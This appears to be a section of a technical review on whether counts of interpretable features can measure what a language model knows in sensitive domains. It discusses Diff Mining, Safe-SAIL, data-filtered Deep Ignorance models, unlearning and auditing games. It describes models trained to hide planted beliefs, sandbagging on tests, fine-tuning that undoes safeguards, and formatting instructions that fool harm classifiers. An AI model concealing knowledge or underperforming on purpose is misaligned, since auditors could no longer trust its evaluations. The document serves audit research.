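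### Diff Mining

All these comparisons need a dictionary, and most need labels. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid both by looking at the model's predictions. The method runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text $x$ and computes how much the score of each possible next token $v$, called its logit, has changed:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

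It then lists the $K$ tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each token makes the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\,v \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest } \Delta^v(x)\,\right]$$

Typical settings are 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each, and $K = 100$. The output is a ranked list of words. If a model has learned about baking, "cake" may rise even in an article about something else.

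This method also relies on counting, but it avoids several problems with counting features. The two models share a vocabulary, so there is no need to match units between them, and tokens don't need descriptions. The method works only if both models split text into the same tokens, but it doesn't require access to their weights or activations.

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic added a multiple of the same differences to the model's scores while it wrote, which made the model mention being tested more often. Too large a multiple can make the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues avoid this problem because they analyse the differences without generating text from them.

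The main test in *Diff Mining* used a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. The false facts were diluted with ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part false facts, to make the subject harder to detect. At every dilution, *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, a method that reads the average change in activations on unrelated text. An AI agent investigating the model also reached better conclusions with the *Diff Mining* list. The Activation Difference Lens doesn't use labelled features, so the result doesn't show that *Diff Mining* is better than ranking features by growth.

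The method also worked on models whose training data would have revealed little. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, with no mention of animals, and "cats", "kitten" and "furry" were among its top tokens.

A harder case involved the same kind of test model as the concealment analysis. The model had 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer and had been trained to hide them. A single pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was on the list at 12.5% of positions, and it matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The list gave an auditor some idea of the hidden beliefs themselves, whereas the feature analysis had found signs of how the model conceals things.

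Some of the matches are weaker than that one. Ordinary words such as "for" and "on" made the list at 7–8% of positions, which suggests that rates this low could be noise. Kocher and colleagues give the tokens for 13 of the beliefs, and four of these (Hindi, population, Perl and poetry) depend on tokens that appeared no more often than "for". "Math" and "Tech" are general enough that they might match something on any list of 52 beliefs. Checking the tokens against a list of beliefs that nobody had planted would show how many matches to expect by chance.

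As with SAEs, the results depend on which text is used. With multilingual passages, words for colours ranked highest and revealed a belief about Spanish responses. The word "odds" appeared with school maths problems and revealed a belief about probabilities.

A control fine-tune would be useful here too. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data, pornographic words often rose as well, possibly because the further training undid some earlier suppression. The method also detects only differences, which is a larger limitation for a sensitive domain. If the base model already contained knowledge of how to culture a pathogen and fine-tuning did not change it, the scores of the relevant words would barely change and the list would not show it.

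## Counts and behavioural tests in sensitive domains

Comparing two models can't reveal knowledge that both have, so an auditor looking for it needs an inventory of a single model's features. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the most detailed inventories so far for sensitive domains. It lists 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model.

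### How *Safe-SAIL* arrived at 1,758 features

Weng and colleagues used activations to pick out candidate features and described only those. They took queries that contained a risky concept and had a language model rewrite each one without the concept, changing as little else as possible. In one pair, a report of a man shot dead by police became a report of a man injured by police.

Suppose a category has $n$ such pairs. Let $Q_{C,i}$ be 1 if a feature is active on the original query in pair $i$, and let $Q_{D,i}$ be 1 if it is active on the rewritten one. The feature's precision and recall are

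$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{\sum_i Q_{C,i} + \sum_i Q_{D,i}} \qquad\quad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{n}$$

The researchers used a benchmark with more than 70 categories of risk and kept features with a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. For example, a feature that fires on 30 of 100 originals and 8 of their rewrites has a precision of 30/38, or 0.79, and a recall of 0.30, so it passes.

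Comparing a text with a version that a language model has rewritten to remove the concept is a harder test than comparing it with random text, but rewriting can change more than the concept. When the language model removed an insult, it also made a crude question polite, so a feature for informal English might be mistaken for a feature for insults.

A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote the descriptions. The researchers scored them by simulation, which measures the correlation between the activations predicted from a description and the real ones. Predicting activations for eight segments of each text, instead of every token, cut the cost by about 55% and gave similar scores. DeepSeek-R1's descriptions averaged 0.33. The researchers consider a description interpretable if it scores above 0.2, and about a fifth scored below that.

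The inventory covers five of the model's 36 layers, from the first to the last, and counts such as the 309 pornography features are totals over all five. Weng and colleagues don't break the full inventory down by layer, but one of their experiments used 1,058 safety features from layer 17 alone. If those belong to the published set, that layer contains about 60% of the set. Adding up layers can also count a concept several times if the model carries it from one layer to the next.

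The total depends even more on how the researchers set up the SAE. They trained six SAEs on layer 17, each with 20,480 features, and applied the same procedure to all of them.

| Activations used | Active features per token | Safety features | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| Feed-forward output | 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| Feed-forward output | 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
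| Feed-forward output | 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| Feed-forward output | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Full layer output | 200 | 505 | 0.34 |

The domain share therefore ranges from zero to 5.7% for one layer of one model, depending on the SAE. The SAE with no safety features reconstructed the activations best, and the one with the most had the least accurate descriptions on average. Weng and colleagues preferred the setting that produced the most safety features. That makes sense for building a catalogue, but a count chosen for being the largest isn't a neutral measurement of the model.

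They also trained the SAEs on queries and responses about the same four domains, which probably raised the totals further. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that better coverage in the training text can be mistaken for a better SAE design.

### When the count and the test disagree

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of safety-relevant features. They thought the interesting part was that researchers could find these features at scale and intervene on them. They wanted further work on when the features activate and which circuits they belong to, and researchers cannot learn either of these from a count.

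*Less is Enough* (2026) nevertheless interprets counts as evidence about safety. It compares how many toxicity features are active in three chat models on a toxicity-detection task. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the most, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the fewest explicitly toxic ones, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was in between. The paper suggests that stronger safety training suppresses toxic features. This is possible, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so counts unrelated to safety would match the expected order one time in six. The models also come from different families, and differences between their dictionaries could produce the same pattern.

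An auditor has to compare a count with a behavioural test to find out what the count means. The comparison has four possible outcomes, each with more than one explanation.

| | High test score | Low test score |
|---|---|---|
| **High count** | The model knows the subject, or it has learned enough about it to guess well | The model recognises the subject in order to refuse, knows only general facts about it, or hides what it knows |
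| **Low count** | The model relies on general features, or the dictionary missed the relevant ones | The model lacks the knowledge, or both measurements missed it |

A high feature count and a high behavioural test score don't show that the counted features produce the score. Weng and colleagues tested for this link in a few features by amplifying them. Amplifying one pornography feature raised the rate of unsafe responses from 22% to 74%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 49.8% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Weaker amplification raised unsafe responses only to 29% and still lowered the MMLU score to 41.3%. The experiment shows that the feature influences whether the model complies, but not that it holds any knowledge.

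A high count with a low score could be a sign of good safety training. When Weng and colleagues gave Qwen an English request involving the sexual exploitation of a child, features for individual words became active first, then features for exploitation, and the model refused. With a Hindi request, the exploitation features were weak or absent and the model did not refuse. This is only one case study, but in it fewer active features went with less safe behaviour, the reverse of the interpretation in *Less is Enough*.

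The low score may also come from the test. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) gave several small chat models 75 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to nearly hazardous. Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of them when the prompts had the usual chat formatting and none when they didn't. It also refused none when answers were limited to 80 tokens. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so an auditor who wants to validate a count needs to test knowledge rather than refusal.

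DeLeeuw also looked for features that stay active when a model refuses. In a set of 300 prompts, features selected as hazardous were active during refusals on 39% of the most hazardous prompts. Features selected as refusal features were active on 82% of the harmless prompts, even though the model answered them. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology instead of refusal. The results are weak evidence about either kind of feature, because the project took one weekend and many of the selected features represented general technical and governance vocabulary.

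The opposite case, a low count with a high score, is the most worrying for an auditor. Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and identified three features that were generally active when the model recognised a site as pornographic. For OnlyFans, the model was highly confident that the site had adult content, but the three features were barely active. Either the model used features that nobody had identified, or it did not associate OnlyFans with explicit content in the same way as the other sites.

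Harmful knowledge can also be spread over features that look harmless individually. Bricken and colleagues trained a simple decision tree to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Its three features concerned dangerous or contagious pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. A sorter would probably file the first under biological weapons, but might file the second under engineering and the third under laboratory work. Counting features individually can't capture the combination, which is what matters here.

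Some of the information may be missing from the features. Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the full activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate how active its features are, leaving traces of them in the residual.

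After removing dangerous knowledge from a model, a developer would hope to see a low feature count and a low test score. These results are reassuring only if each measurement could have detected the knowledge. Both measurements can miss it in the same model, because the dictionary may be too small to have a feature for a rare subject and the model may deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging).

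### Models whose knowledge researchers controlled

The four outcomes are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model because nobody knows exactly what it has learned. The best evidence would come from models whose knowledge researchers have deliberately limited. Such models exist, but no published study appears to have compared their domain counts with their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

The most useful set of models comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. To build the filters, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training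 stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A less strict filter passed those documents to a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. They also ran a cloze test, in which they compared the probabilities the model gave each answer without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

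| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

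Filtering worked, and the knowledge was hard to restore. During 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, the filtered models resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models are a good test for domain counts because their low scores are unlikely to come from hiding knowledge or refusing to answer.

A filtered model might have nearly as many biothreat features as the unfiltered one, despite knowing much less. SAE features usually correspond to concepts, such as a type of virus, whereas the test measures knowledge of facts about them. The filtered models lacked many of these facts, but they could evidently follow technical writing on the subject, because they could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer.

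If the count did fall, the auditor would have to find out why. The strict filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology, so the sorter might have fewer biology features to accept by mistake.

These models also can't show whether counts follow finer differences in knowledge. The four filtered models scored within three percentage points of each other on multiple choice. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so in practice the models provide only two levels of knowledge, filtered and unfiltered. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including one with a much weaker filter that removed only 0.9% of the main-stage documents. That model might provide a level in between.

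Adding the removed text back is another way to create intermediate levels. *Bergson* (2026) presents a tool for tracing what a model knows to its training data, and describes fine-tuning a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the biothreat papers. Removing the 10% of tokens that the tool rated most influential increased the model's error on the biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The amount of text on a subject is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model learns from it, and a count should be compared with test scores as well as the amount of text.

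Auditors could use two of the released models to test whether a count responds to knowledge or only to vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the filtered models' lack of knowledge more durable. Further training on such documents often raised their test scores instead. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Such text could also create biology features, and the count would then rise with the score even though the models had gained no correct knowledge.

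Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge after training. One such method, circuit breaking, changes a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones. An auditor who applied the original model's dictionary would probably find that the harmful features no longer activated. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguard quickly failed. The features would have been missing because the model had stopped using the old directions, even though it still had the knowledge.

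The closest published work to a validated domain count involves unlearned models. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied an unlearning method to three chat models until their WMDP scores fell to about 30%. For each model, they trained a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on the original and unlearned versions. They had a language model describe the features and assign each description to a one- or two-word category, then checked whether the categories of the changed features matched the MMLU subjects where the model had got worse.

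The match was 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guessing. Labelled features can therefore help predict a change in test scores. However, Kassem and colleagues were looking for side effects, such as damage to chemistry knowledge after biology knowledge was removed, and did not ask whether the number of hazard features predicts hazardous knowledge. They also considered only whether a category was present, not its size.

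The accuracy figures also need care, because a method that names many subjects will do well if many subjects have declined. In another of their experiments, random guessing had a precision of 100%, which would require every subject it named to have declined. The crosscoder's decoder norms shifted downwards as the researchers increased the amount of forgetting, in line with the fall in performance. This result is more relevant to domain counts, but the dose-response relationship it shows concerns the strength of the features, not how many belong to a domain.

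In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six methods for making an image generator stop drawing chosen concepts. Nudity and several erased objects could reappear even though the edited model no longer drew them from ordinary prompts, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters showed limited recovery. The audit supplied some information from the original model, so a recovered concept was not necessarily still stored in the edited one. Even so, a model's failure to draw something is poor evidence that it has lost all ability to do so.

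In auditing games, one team gives a model a secret and another team tries to find it. Researchers have used labelled features as clues in these games rather than counting them. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigating models with hidden behaviours could request the features active on 50 fixed prompts. Before the agent saw the features, another language model discarded those about syntax and kept only positions where the active features formed a coherent group. This filtering makes the list easier to read but useless for counting, since it removes features according to how helpful they seem.

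*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how a lack of dictionaries can limit even this use. The auditing team tested five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming. Those two were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which had a public SAE, while each of the three honest models was based on a different model. Training more SAEs would have taken too much time and computation, so the team examined features only in the two underperforming models and could not tell whether the same signs would have appeared in an honest one. A count has the same weakness if the auditor computes it only for models already under suspicion.

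### Rival measurements

A domain count would be useful if it revealed something that simpler methods miss. The most obvious alternative is a multiple-choice test. It gives each model one score on a fixed set of questions, so researchers can compare two models without matching their dictionaries. But writing the questions is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP questions and datasets, far more than it costs to describe a dictionary. The tests also cover only factual knowledge, and a dangerous project might need practical skills or the ability to use tools or interpret images.

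Uplift studies come closer to the real concern because they measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Someone who already has the facts may still benefit from help with planning or troubleshooting, and a list of weapons features would probably not capture a model's ability to give that help. These studies are much slower than a multiple-choice test, their results depend on who takes part, and a model that withholds its help will appear to provide no uplift.

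Linear probes, like domain counts, are based on the model's internals, but the auditor trains them on examples of the chosen subject instead of searching a dictionary for it. Bricken and colleagues compared a probe on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations with a classifier using SAE features and found that they performed similarly. The probe was slightly better on prompts written by people. The feature classifier was better on prompts in unfamiliar forms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 to the probe's 0.90 when the researchers translated prompts into other languages or encoded them.

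The features also helped expose a flaw in both classifiers. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless training examples. Adding such instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both classifiers rate almost all of them as harmless. People could find this shortcut because the features had readable examples. This is a good argument for using labelled features to check a probe, but it doesn't support counting them.

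A probe that recognises prompts about weapons shows only that the model represents the subject of its input. To measure knowledge, the probe has to predict something the text doesn't state. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) takes this approach with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. A probe trained on 37 examples predicted the virulence of influenza viruses 77% better from Evo 2's activations than from those of Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that filtering had not removed all the relevant knowledge, although a general language model is a weak comparison for a specialist one. A probe can also learn part of the task from its training examples, so the auditor should repeat the test on a similar model that never saw the relevant data.

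A probe still seems the better choice for a subject the auditor can name, because the auditor can measure the probe's accuracy directly. The count's one remaining advantage is that nobody has to collect examples of the subject first.

### The missing validation study

A direct test of domain counts would use a harmless subject and models that have learned known amounts of it. Cheese-making would work well because it has technical facts and practical procedures, and it is close to larger subjects such as microbiology and farming, much as biological weapons are close to medicine. Researchers could remove all text about cheese-making from a training corpus, then train eight models with 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of it put back. Text on unrelated subjects would fill the gap, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning one filtered model on eight different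 mixtures instead would take less compute.

Before counting, the researchers would fix the definition of cheese-making, the labeller, the sorter, the layers and the dictionary settings. They would train perhaps five dictionaries per model on one shared corpus and average the counts, so that no single random starting value could decide the result. The person checking the sorter's decisions should not know which model had received which dose. Another team would test all eight models with multiple-choice and cloze questions whose answers are hard to guess.

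The researchers could then rank the models by count and by test score, and measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and there are $n$ models with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With eight models, it must reach about 0.74 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so the squared differences in rank can add up to at most 22. The table shows two invented results.

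| Rank by test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by count, first method | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank by count, second method | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

For the first method, the squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/504 = 0.88 and the method passes. For the second, they add up to 26, so the correlation is 0.69 and the method fails, even though its ranking is broadly right. With only eight models, a study would reach the threshold about four times in ten if the true correlation were 0.7. Raising that to eight in ten would take around 15 models.

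Passing this test would show that counts rise with knowledge in favourable conditions, but not that they are useful, because an auditor could have asked the models about cheese instead. Two additions would make the study more relevant to safety. The first is to train extra models on text that mentions cheese without explaining how to make it, such as restaurant reviews. If their counts were as high as those of models trained on cheese-making manuals, the count would be measuring exposure to the subject rather than knowledge of how to make cheese.

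The second is to train copies of the eight models to refuse questions about cheese-making, or to answer them badly on purpose. The researchers would count features in these copies and compare the counts with the original models' scores. All eight copies would score low on behavioural tests, so a count that still ranked them correctly would provide information that the tests could not. Refusal training might also add cheese features, and comparing each copy with its original would show how many.

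The researchers should test rival methods on the same copies. One is a linear probe. Another is to measure the model's average error when it predicts unseen text about cheese-making, which needs no dictionary or labels and may still work after refusal training. If either method ranks the models as well as the count does, an auditor has little reason to use the count. If the count does better, the researchers could repeat the study with a few other harmless subjects, then try the same fixed procedure on the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models, where the subject is the one auditors care about.
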